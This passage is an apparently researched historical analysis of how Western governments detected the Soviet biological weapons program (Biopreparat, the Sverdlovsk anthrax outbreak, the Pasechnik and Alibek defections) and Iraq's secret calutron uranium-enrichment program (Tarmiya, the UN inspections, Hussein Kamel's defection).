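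Leitenberg found no mention of the American messages in the Central Committee papers he has seen, but this is weak evidence because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. His interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and weapons scientists are somewhat better evidence, though he can have interviewed few people from the leadership of 1971. He also found that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American program between 1971 and 1992. The Soviet program continued anyway, which suggests that its backers did not depend on the rumor.

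### A drug industry with a second purpose

Biopreparat and the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health ran most of the program. The Defense Ministry had its own sites and staff. Biopreparat was nominally civilian, but Davis says its money came from the military budget. Its secret program, code-named Ferment, applied genetic engineering to disease organisms.

Biopreparat included research institutes, production plants and factories that built specialized equipment. Some establishments were fronts that did only legitimate work. Because Biopreparat made its own equipment, it could place fewer orders abroad, where a foreign intelligence service might have noticed them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the program also spent hard currency, so it was not fully self-sufficient.

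Soviet officials described the whole network as part of a national effort to modernize biology. The explanation was believable because Soviet biology really was behind. It also accounted for the expensive new laboratories, the large fermenters, and the scientists working on dangerous diseases.

Officials had further explanations ready in case someone looked more closely. If visitors found equipment that made no commercial sense, their hosts could say it was for defense against biological attack, which the convention allows. At one institute, the hosts said that a system for modeling how aerosols drift over towns and countryside was for studying pollution from chimneys. Davis says the Soviet government had prepared such answers for years because it thought other countries might one day add inspections to the convention.

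The program's managers also kept its purpose from much of the Soviet state. Politburo papers referred to it as "Special Problems". When Davis met Biopreparat staff in 1991, he thought some of them had probably never heard of the convention. Guards kept outsiders away from the institutes, though they tried not to look military. At an immunology institute, Davis noticed that everyone wore civilian clothes but that guns hung on the guardroom wall.

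The Soviet Union kept much of its capacity to produce biological weapons idle. By Leitenberg's count, it had at least seven or eight plants, including one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, that would start production only if a major war with the United States seemed likely. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Idle plants have no weapons to store or ship, so an intelligence service has little to find except the building. To learn a plant's purpose, it needs the mobilization plans or a source who has read them.

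The military's stockpiles and its Aral Sea test site were easier to notice than anything at Biopreparat, but they pointed to the Defense Ministry.

### How large it was

The total number of sites was probably around 50, but it depends mostly on whether one counts places that did no weapons work. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities for all four organizations, plus the test site. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under various civilian covers. Davis counts some 50 establishments in Biopreparat alone, including the fronts.

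The staff figures differ more. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history, gives 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. That is about half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but the Soviet program lasted some 65 years, so fewer than 65,000 may have worked on it at any one time. For Biopreparat alone, Davis gives tens of thousands over 25 years, while The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* gives several thousand scientists and technicians. The lower figure may leave out support staff and people who made ordinary products.

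The cost is even less certain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas put it at billions of rubles, plus the hard currency. Even a more exact ruble figure would be hard to compare with Western budgets, because the Soviet government set its own prices and exchange rates.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The first serious leak came from a military plant that was not part of Biopreparat. In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. Most of them lived or worked south of Compound 19, a Ministry of Defense microbiology facility.

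The military told no one the nature of the outbreak, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more people if they had known. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. News of the accident still reached the outside world in the fall of 1979, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, and the Western press reported it early in 1980. American officials blamed the outbreak on an accident at a Soviet weapons plant.

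Later in 1980, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals reported that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city, and that people had caught it by eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals.

Much of this was true. Anthrax had circulated among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle had died in nearby villages that April. Local officials had also responded as if meat was the cause, putting up posters warning people about uninspected meat and confiscating and burning it at highway checkpoints.

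### The scientists who found the meat story plausible

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking Soviet officials to let independent scientists visit Sverdlovsk. In 1986 he tried again, and they invited him to Moscow to talk to four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of these physicians toured the United States in 1988 and reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. They said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died and that all the skin patients had survived.

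Four of the American scientists who heard the visitors later helped investigate the outbreak. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the visitors' case seemed plausible but needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infections.

The Americans were wrong to find the Soviet account plausible, but their mistake was understandable. The visitors were doctors who had treated patients, and their death toll was close to the one investigators later established. The Americans could not check the cause of death because the Soviets controlled every document and witness. They asked for the right evidence, and Meselson kept asking until he got it.

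The US government had also damaged its credibility. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of attacking people with a toxin called "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined the evidence and concluded that the samples were bee droppings. People who had followed that dispute had good reason to doubt the government's claims about Sverdlovsk.

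### How investigators traced the release

As Soviet censorship weakened, Russian newspapers began in 1990 to print interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official explanation that meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak. Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies that year then published their findings. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the victims had inhaled the spores.

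Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993 to find out where the spores had come from. They first reconstructed the list of patients without the hospital records. Their main source was a list of 68 dead that officials had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The team compared it with gravestones, notes from 42 autopsies, and surviving hospital lists. They dropped three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. This left 66 dead, and 11 survivors brought the total to 77 patients.

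The team then set out to find where the patients had been when they were infected. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or people close to them. The team knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked, and plotted where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were inside a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients worked outside the strip but lived in it.

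The movements of five army reservists helped to fix the date. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, an army base inside the strip. Classes began on Monday 2 April and the first patient in the study fell ill on 4 April, so the spores must have escaped between those dates.

The team checked the weather records from the city's airport. During those days, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it did so in fewer than 2 percent of the readings for the rest of the month. Farther out, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound. Contaminated meat could hardly have produced this pattern, since people would have carried it home in every direction.

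The team concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April, and estimated that it weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. This small release gave foreign governments the best evidence they would have for the next ten years.

One Russian official objected that a leak from the compound should have caused far more cases nearby than farther away. The team replied that a cloud gets wider as it drifts, so it reaches more people even as it thins out. The team could not explain why no patient was younger than 24.

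Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. It was very strong evidence of where the spores came from, but it did not establish what staff at the compound were doing with them. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the convention allows. The study also revealed nothing about Biopreparat.

### What Western services suspected before 1989

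In the 1980s Western governments had none of this evidence, but several reached the right conclusion. According to the US State Department (2025), the United States first formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in a January 1984 report to Congress. Davis says that by the second half of the decade, British defence intelligence firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program.

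The analysts had "quite a lot of the bones", in Davis's words, but knew very little about the weapons. They were still debating whether any Soviet program was meant for use on the battlefield or to decide a whole war. Apparently nobody in the West could show what the civilian institutes were doing.

They also had trouble convincing anyone outside government. Academic scientists heavily criticized their claims, and Davis says officials had to be very sure before making such a serious accusation in public.

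### Pasechnik's defection

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013). British officials debriefed him over a long period and soon shared the results with the United States.

Pasechnik described a large, expensive network that had operated across the Soviet Union since the early 1970s. Davis remembers that his heart sank when he read the first short message about it, because it indicated that much of the program was strategic, meaning it could alter the outcome of a war.

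The interview with Davis also presents it as fact that the Soviet Union could put germs on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg disagrees. He found evidence of spray systems and small bombs for aircraft that could not have reached the American mainland outside Alaska, but no evidence of a missile warhead, so the likely targets were Europe and China. Leitenberg's account is more reliable here because he had internal Soviet documents as well as interviews with people from the program.

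The two governments kept the defection quiet. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik that January and said the British press had never done so before. Zilinskas writes that a newspaper first identified him in 1994. By either date, more than three years passed before most people could learn who had exposed the program.

### How the Kremlin responded

Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik could reveal a great deal. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, collected internal papers that record how they decided what to say. Hoffman (2010) published several of these papers in translation in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

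A memo of 19 December 1989 records a decision to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes, although the memo also contains a hint of a link to the military compound. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet denials of having biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

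The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. That date comes from Hoffman. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but Hoffman's date is better because it fits both the notes of the Soviet official who received the ambassadors and the Kremlin's reaction. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent President Gorbachev a letter about the program. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that officials were lying to their own president as well as to other countries.

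It is less clear how much Gorbachev knew before the letter, and Hoffman says his role in that period is uncertain. Leitenberg says the Politburo had been discussing the program since November 1986, when it considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal when he denied its existence to Western leaders. Most of those denials came after the letter, so by then Gorbachev had been told enough to know they were false, even if his officials had hidden the details.

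On 17 May James Baker, the American secretary of state, raised the matter with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, and handed him a paper setting out what the United States knew. They were travelling by car to Zagorsk, a monastery town where a military institute worked on viruses as weapons. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be true, but would check.

Zaikov's office spent part of July drafting a formal answer for Shevardnadze, who gave it to Baker on 1 August: "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an unpleasant story involving Baker that he did not want to tell, and wrote that lying was always unproductive.

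By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and diplomats privately pressed the Soviet government about the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev was losing power at home, and Western leaders needed his agreement on the future of Germany and on nuclear arms. As with Dimona in the 1960s, governments that had good evidence of a secret program put other interests ahead of a public confrontation.

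### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, a small American and British team spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in January 1991. The team visited four supposedly civilian sites: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

The hosts used many of the methods that Israel had used at Dimona. They gave long speeches to use up the schedule, banned video cameras, and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. They had also had plenty of time to clean up, and Davis remembers the laboratories as spotless.

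At Obolensk, one of the sites near Moscow, the team came to a large steel chamber. When they asked for light, the hosts said the bulb or the switch was broken. A colleague passed Davis a small torch, and a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go for several minutes, apparently because he thought it was a secret sampling device. Inside, Davis saw dents all over the inner part of a heavy door and took them as a sign of explosive tests. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door when it did not fit.

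At Koltsovo, the Siberian site, the team asked about smallpox in two buildings. Staff denied having any. The tour then stopped for about an hour while the hosts telephoned around the site, apparently to find out how to answer. Davis concluded that the institute was developing smallpox as a weapon. His main evidence at the time was a set of test chambers better suited to weapons than to medicine, and he says others later confirmed his conclusion.

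None of this was conclusive, and Davis was recalling it years later. But the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, whereas the American teams at Dimona had gone home reassured. The difference was mostly due to Pasechnik. Davis and his colleagues had already learned from him what each institute was for, so they took a broken light or an hour of telephone calls as a sign that they were close to something.

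### Alibek's defection and Yeltsin's admission

Ken Alibek, an army colonel and the second most senior scientist in Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that he had spent seventeen years in the organization and that his debriefings gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. He had an obvious interest in stressing the value of his information, but *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reports that he confirmed what Pasechnik had revealed. This confirmation from a second senior witness mattered because Moscow was still denying almost everything Pasechnik had said.

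Boris Yeltsin, who took over in Moscow as the Soviet Union dissolved, publicly admitted under American pressure in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had had an offensive biological weapons program. He issued a decree in April to end it. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted military work caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief. But the chairman of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt that the infection had started at the military plant.

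Yeltsin also promised to dismiss the officers who had run the program. According to Leitenberg, he did not, and the men who had advised him to continue it kept their posts.

### Three sites that stayed closed

More people left the program during 1992, and the American and British governments concluded that work was still going on that September. The same month, they pressed Russia into a joint agreement called the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised to let foreign experts into the military's biological facilities, which the 1991 team had not seen.

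The negotiations failed. A British minister told Parliament that the working group had met only twice, in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that September (Hansard, 1999). It spent part of its time on a document setting out rules for visits to military sites. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who he says dragged out the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but Yeltsin had lost interest.

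Foreign experts gained regular access to the civilian part of the program because the United States and the European Union paid to convert institutes that had belonged to Biopreparat and the Agriculture Ministry. Leitenberg considers this access good evidence that the institutes had moved on to legitimate work. Russia has never opened the three main Defense Ministry laboratories to international examination. It had far more to gain from opening the civilian institutes, which needed foreign money, than from opening the military ones, which its defense budget still supported.

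### The current American assessment

In its April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department concludes that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating the convention. It says that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and can produce and deploy weapons for a range of military purposes. Russian officials now claim that the Soviet Union never had an offensive program.

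The public version of the report gives little direct evidence of current weapons work. It mentions expensive renovations in 2024 at the virus institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk. It also says that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange, and that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old program. All of this fits a weapons program, but also a secretive military modernizing a defensive laboratory. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the closed laboratories were still doing offensive work. The State Department may have classified evidence that settles the question, as its report allows for further information at a higher classification.

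The US government was right about the Soviet program in 1984, when many scientists doubted it, but wrong about yellow rain.

### The detection dates

The fairest point to measure the time to detection from is the Central Committee's decision at the end of 1971. Foreign governments had a first signal by the fall of 1979 at the latest, almost eight years after the decision, when news of the Sverdlovsk outbreak got out. That signal pointed to the Defense Ministry, not Biopreparat. Western services may have had some earlier hints about Biopreparat, but no public record gives a date for them.

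The detection lag was shorter for the treaty violation than for Biopreparat itself. The United States formally concluded in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, a lag of about twelve years. Britain and the United States recognized Biopreparat as a weapons organization after Pasechnik defected in late October 1989, and were confident enough to protest the following May. The lag for Biopreparat was therefore about eighteen years, compared with a little under three for the reactor at Dimona.

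## How Iraq built undeclared plants alongside inspected ones

Iraq was an early member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and throughout the 1980s IAEA staff regularly visited its main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were secretly building uranium separators on the same site. Unlike Biopreparat, which a defector exposed, Iraq's program was discovered by foreign governments only after Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers.

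### The strike on Osirak

Iraq's secret program grew out of an open one. In the mid-1970s Iraq ordered a large research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. Some sources give its thermal power as 70 megawatts and others as 40. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, explains that it was a 70-megawatt model, but an added heavy water component would have limited it to 40. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in an attack that took less than two minutes.

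Osirak could have made plutonium, though not easily. Its fuel was about 93 percent uranium-235, so it contained little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. To make plutonium, operators would have had to put other uranium inside or around the core. Iraqi scientists estimated in 1979 that they could make 2 kilograms a year. French estimates were about 4 kilograms and Israeli ones about 8. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram, or 10 with a full blanket of uranium around the core, but it thought the IAEA or the French would notice the blanket. At the rate the Iraqi scientists estimated, Iraq would have needed four years to make the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon.

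Reiter argues that Iraq could not have done this unnoticed. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who reported daily. This would also have used up fuel faster than normal research, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics replied that Iraq could work between inspections or block them, as it had for a few months in 1980. The permanent presence of French staff is the best answer to this objection, but the contract guaranteed their access only until 1989.

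People also disagree about how the strike affected Iraq's ambitions. According to Reiter, Jeremy Tamsett argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter himself thinks the strike mainly made Saddam Hussein more determined. That September, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

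Those figures compare the program's size before the strike with its size years later, so they can't show how much of the growth the strike caused. Iraqi testimony is more direct, but the witnesses had their own interests. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Jafar told inspectors the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had an obvious reason to blame Israel for a program that broke Iraq's treaty promises. Another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, wrote that Saddam had ordered a bomb as early as December 1979, but a former colleague and two former inspectors have questioned Hamza's reliability.

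Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on newer Iraqi sources and concluded that the strike had mixed effects. In her account, it set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* quotes her as calling the earlier political support for a bomb "inconsistent at best". Her conclusion is the most convincing of the three because it explains both why Iraq spent so much more after 1981 and why it had no bomb ten years later.

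The strike also made Iraq's nuclear work harder to monitor. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have spent years at Osirak, but no foreigner was watching the work that replaced it.

### Why Iraq stayed in the treaty

After the strike, an Iraqi government task force considered leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kay (1993), an American who led three of the later inspection teams, described the debate in a talk. The diplomats wanted to stay because leaving would attract attention, while the scientists wanted to leave because membership had not protected Osirak. Saddam asked Jafar whether staying would hinder the secret program at all, and Jafar said it would not. In Reiter's version, Jafar himself argued for staying, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

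Jafar's confidence was justified. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, point out that safeguards applied to declared material, not facilities. The declared material at Tuwaitha was mainly fuel for two small reactors, a 0.8-megawatt French one and a 5-megawatt Soviet one. Inspectors had no routine reason to enter a building that officially contained no nuclear material. Iraqi engineers built several generations of electromagnetic separators in other buildings on the site during the early 1980s. Other teams there worked on centrifuge, laser and chemical enrichment.

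No treaty member ever asked the IAEA for a special inspection in Iraq or offered evidence to justify one. The agency would probably have rejected such evidence, because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

Iraq also cheated with equipment that inspectors knew about. Its scientists put uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display, irradiated it in the Soviet reactor, and separated about 3 grams of plutonium. They obtained another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Six grams is less than a thousandth of what a bomb needs, but separating it gave them practice in reprocessing.

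### A method from the 1940s

An electromagnetic separator, or calutron, turns a uranium compound into a beam of electrically charged atoms and sends it through a magnetic field, which bends the beam into an arc. The arc's radius depends on the square root of an atom's mass. Uranium-235 atoms are about 1.3 percent lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so the radius of their arc is about 0.6 percent smaller. In Iraq's larger machines, the radius was one meter, so the two streams were about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle, which was far enough for separate collectors to catch them.

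Calutrons enrich uranium slowly. Iraq designed its ion sources, the devices that produce the beam, for a current of 150 milliamps and expected them to run 55 percent of the time. With natural uranium, each beam would carry only about 46 grams of uranium-235 a year, even if the collectors caught all of it. Making 25 kilograms a year would take more than 500 such sources, along with huge magnets and a lot of electricity. The United States had turned to gaseous diffusion after the Second World War, and most specialists considered calutrons obsolete.

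Iraqi scientists compared the available uranium enrichment methods in 1981 and ranked electromagnetic separation first, for reasons Albright lists. The US government had declassified much of the technology, and the basic science was easy to master. Calutrons, the machines this method uses, are large and stationary, so inexperienced engineers could build them more easily than fast-spinning centrifuges. If one machine broke down, the others could keep working. The main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraq also had cheap hydroelectric power that it often left unused. Its engineers expected modern electronic controls to keep the machines running much more of the time than the wartime versions.

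RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) criticizes experts for assuming that Iraq would choose the most sophisticated of some twenty known routes to a bomb. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent specialists. Even after inspectors began to uncover calutrons, some experts doubted that Iraq had relied on them. This was surprising, since the United States had used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

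### How Iraq disguised its purchases

With its coil, an Iraqi calutron magnet was about 5.5 meters across and weighed more than 50 tons, so anyone who saw a finished one would have wondered what it was for. The Iraqi State Electric Establishment, a plausible customer, ordered the iron cores from a European foundry as crude castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion. Iraqi factories then machined them to their final shape, so the foundry's drawing did not show how the iron would be used.

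Kay argued that project managers and ordinary engineers did more for the program than its physicists. Export controls worked best against complete instruments, so Iraq bought parts in different countries and assembled them at home. It also sent graduate students in the same field to several countries at once, which gave it access to different literature and training. Just before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, General Motors sent 12 production engineers to see whether Iraq needed technical training for a planned truck plant. They reported that Iraq was already making its own computer-controlled machine tools and welding with electron beams, which are useful skills for both nuclear work and making trucks.

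Iraq also bought centrifuge equipment, even though it was much more specialized. From 1988 to 1990, a group under the engineer Mahdi Obeidi had extensive help from German experts, whom it met through businessmen already supplying Iraq's missile and arms factories. The group bought enough aluminum tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough magnet parts for 10,000 motors. Some of the machine tools it bought came with fittings designed for centrifuge parts. UN inspectors concluded that the manufacturers may not have known who the final customer was, but that the middlemen certainly did.

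Kay asked Jafar who had supplied the program's maraging steel, a very strong alloy under fairly strict control. Jafar showed him an invoice with the seller's name removed. Iraq had paid only a few cents a pound above the world price, so the supplier had apparently charged little extra for the risk of exposure.

### The plant at Tarmiya

In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav company to build its first full-scale separation plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraqi builders used the same plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. The Tarmiya site was about 3.5 kilometers on a side and cost an estimated $2–3 billion. Its main hall measured 80 by 120 meters and had room for 70 separators.

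American satellites could photograph the buildings, and before the war a low-grade report from a human source suggested that the site might be nuclear. According to Kay, photo interpreters rejected the idea because they saw no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power lines. Iraq had buried the power cable and made the surrounding area a military exclusion zone, so the plant did not need its own fence. Kay said in 1993 that the cable ran for 25 kilometers, but he and Davis wrote in their article that it ran for several kilometers.

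Kay believed that Iraq had learned what American satellites could see. Christopher Boyce, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed it satellite secrets, and Kay said some of this information reached Iraq. The United States had also shared intelligence with Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi specialists could work out how the Americans had collected it. Reiter adds that the KGB taught Iraq to disperse its factories and hide their heat. In the talk, Kay gave no documents to support his account, but the buried cable is what one would expect if it is true.

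### What American planners knew in January 1991

The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) reports that Western governments thought Iraq's weapons program had been mostly dormant after the Osirak strike, until signs of centrifuge work appeared in the late 1980s. American analysts were right that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. They also had strong evidence that it was trying to enrich uranium, but they did not know how large the effort was or where most of it was.

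The American target list of 16 January 1991, just before the bombing began, included two nuclear sites, Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the end of the war it included eight. By October, UN inspectors had found 21 facilities in Iraq's nuclear program, 16 of which they described as main facilities.

Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were already in the general American catalog of Iraqi installations, but nobody had marked them as nuclear. American aircraft bombed Ash Sharqat because planners thought it was connected with missiles. The planners did not add Al Atheer, where Iraq was developing the bomb itself, to the target list until the last days of the war.

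This ignorance also distorted the first assessments of the bombing. At the end of February, the Defense Intelligence Agency counted five of the eight nuclear targets as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still working. The U.S. Air Force survey later concluded that the air campaign had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for nuclear weapons. Iraq had also moved nuclear fuel and important machinery from known sites to nearby fields.

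Americans discovered by accident that Tarmiya was important. A pilot diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. By Kay's account, photographs from about 48 hours later showed five huge cranes, more than 100 people, and objects like giant frisbees coming out of the wreckage. Commanders did not know what the discs were, but the Iraqi reaction convinced them to destroy the site in much larger raids.

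### How inspectors found the separators

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and allow inspectors into any site. On 19 April Iraq declared that it had no prohibited nuclear materials, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Its amended declaration eight days later covered mainly what the IAEA already knew about and left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer.

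The first inspectors arrived in mid-May and could tell that Tarmiya was not a centrifuge or missile plant, but its main hall puzzled them. The buildings on either side held more than 100 large transformers. During their visit, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. His account would explain why the hall needed so much electricity.

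Later accounts of the inspections describe two more clues. Iraq had held foreigners as human shields at Tuwaitha, and American laboratories reportedly found uranium particles on some former hostages' clothing, with a mix of isotopes that pointed to calutrons. Iraq released the hostages in December 1990, so this evidence left the country before the bombing began, though the laboratories may not have analyzed it by then. Historians usually credit John Googin, a veteran of the Oak Ridge calutron plant, with recognizing the discs in the photographs as parts of separator magnets.

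Meanwhile, intelligence agencies watched Iraq bury large round objects near the two sites, then dig them up and move them. On 23 June inspectors tracked some of the equipment to a military base at Abu Ghraib. Guards refused to let the inspectors in, and the inspectors heard heavy machinery starting up inside. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the base was empty.

Each earlier inspection had given Iraq at least six hours' notice. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Guards kept the inspectors out of the main area but let some of them climb a water tower inside the fence. From there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back of the compound. Other members of the team drove 30 kilometers around the site, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired at them, then stopped and searched them,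 but did not find the film. Iraq later presented a substitute convoy, and the team spent two days establishing that it carried none of the photographed equipment.

The photographs made further denial difficult. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq declared its enrichment programs in early July and gave the inspectors drawings and seminars on the separators. Most of the equipment on the trucks had come from Tarmiya. Eight separators were working there when the bombing began, and 17 more were being assembled. The separators had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, and less than a gram enriched above 10 percent.

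### The documents in the parking lot

Iraq still denied that it had meant to build a weapon. Inspectors had visited Al Atheer that summer but had not proved what it was for. Kay recalled that one of them insisted it could not be a weapons site because handling radioactive material in those rooms would have broken American workplace safety rules. The inspector was about 35 and had worked at an American weapons laboratory, mostly in administration. Kay had to show such colleagues what American weapons sites had looked like decades earlier.

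In September Kay led a team of 45 specialists to Baghdad to look for the program's records. On the 23rd they searched a design center and found reports on an implosion bomb, including some on experiments with explosive lenses. The next day they found staff and purchasing records in buildings across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. The files used the program's cover name, Petrochemical-3.

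Some of the inspectors hid papers and computer disks in their clothes. Iraqi security forces held the team in the parking lot for four days, during which inspectors read documents to their headquarters over the telephone. The two sides then agreed that both would copy the papers, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna. The papers linked Al Atheer to the bomb. The inspectors' report on their October 1991 visit records that Iraqi officials acknowledged the weapons work, though Iraq was still hiding a great deal. The Arms Control Association therefore oversimplifies when it writes that Iraq denied having a weapons program until 1995.

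### What Kamel's defection revealed

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in August 1995. As head of the Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization, he had supervised nearly the whole nuclear program since late 1988. Iraq apparently assumed he would tell inspectors everything, and immediately handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. It also surrendered 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fiber for more than 1,000 centrifuges. Davis and Kay had suspected in 1992 that Iraq was hiding more, because the centrifuges it showed inspectors were too crude for the materials it admitted buying.

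The biggest surprise was a crash program that Iraq began in mid-August 1990, just after invading Kuwait. Its own plants were years from producing enough bomb-grade uranium, so the government ordered scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They planned to enrich part of it further and build one bomb within six months. Inspectors had always known about this fuel and had counted it accurately, but that did not stop Iraq from planning to take it.

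Iraq hid the crash program for more than four years from inspectors who had the widest powers any state had ever accepted. The inspectors were also persistent. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, counts 34 IAEA teams and 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997, not including routine monitoring.

In a report that the United Nations (1997) circulated that October, the IAEA said that more than 40 joint inspections since 1996 at sites capable of nuclear work had found no sign of banned equipment, material or activity. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and in 2002 American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

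### Staff, cost and time left to a bomb

Davis and Kay estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, citing Kay's October 1991 testimony to the US Senate. The US Air Force survey's total of more than 20,000 people also comes from Kay, so it does not independently confirm his estimate. If the scientists and workers are separate groups, Davis and Kay's figures add up to about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Albright thinks only a few hundred of these people were essential.

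In 1992 Davis and Kay estimated that the program cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and a year later Kay estimated $7 billion to $12 billion. Both estimates cover equipment and staff for the whole program. Albright says only that enrichment cost more than $1 billion. That minimum is probably far too low, since Tarmiya alone may have cost at least twice as much.

Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb differ mainly because they assume different sources of uranium. Davis and Kay thought in 1992 that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material and, without the war, would have had it between mid-1992 and mid-1993. Drawing on their work, the Wisconsin Project (1993), a group that tracks weapons exports, told Congress that Iraq would probably have been assembling its first bomb by the summer of 1993. Both estimates predate the discovery of the crash program. IAEA inspectors later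 judged that, with the safeguarded fuel, Iraq might have finished a crude device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved some remaining technical problems.

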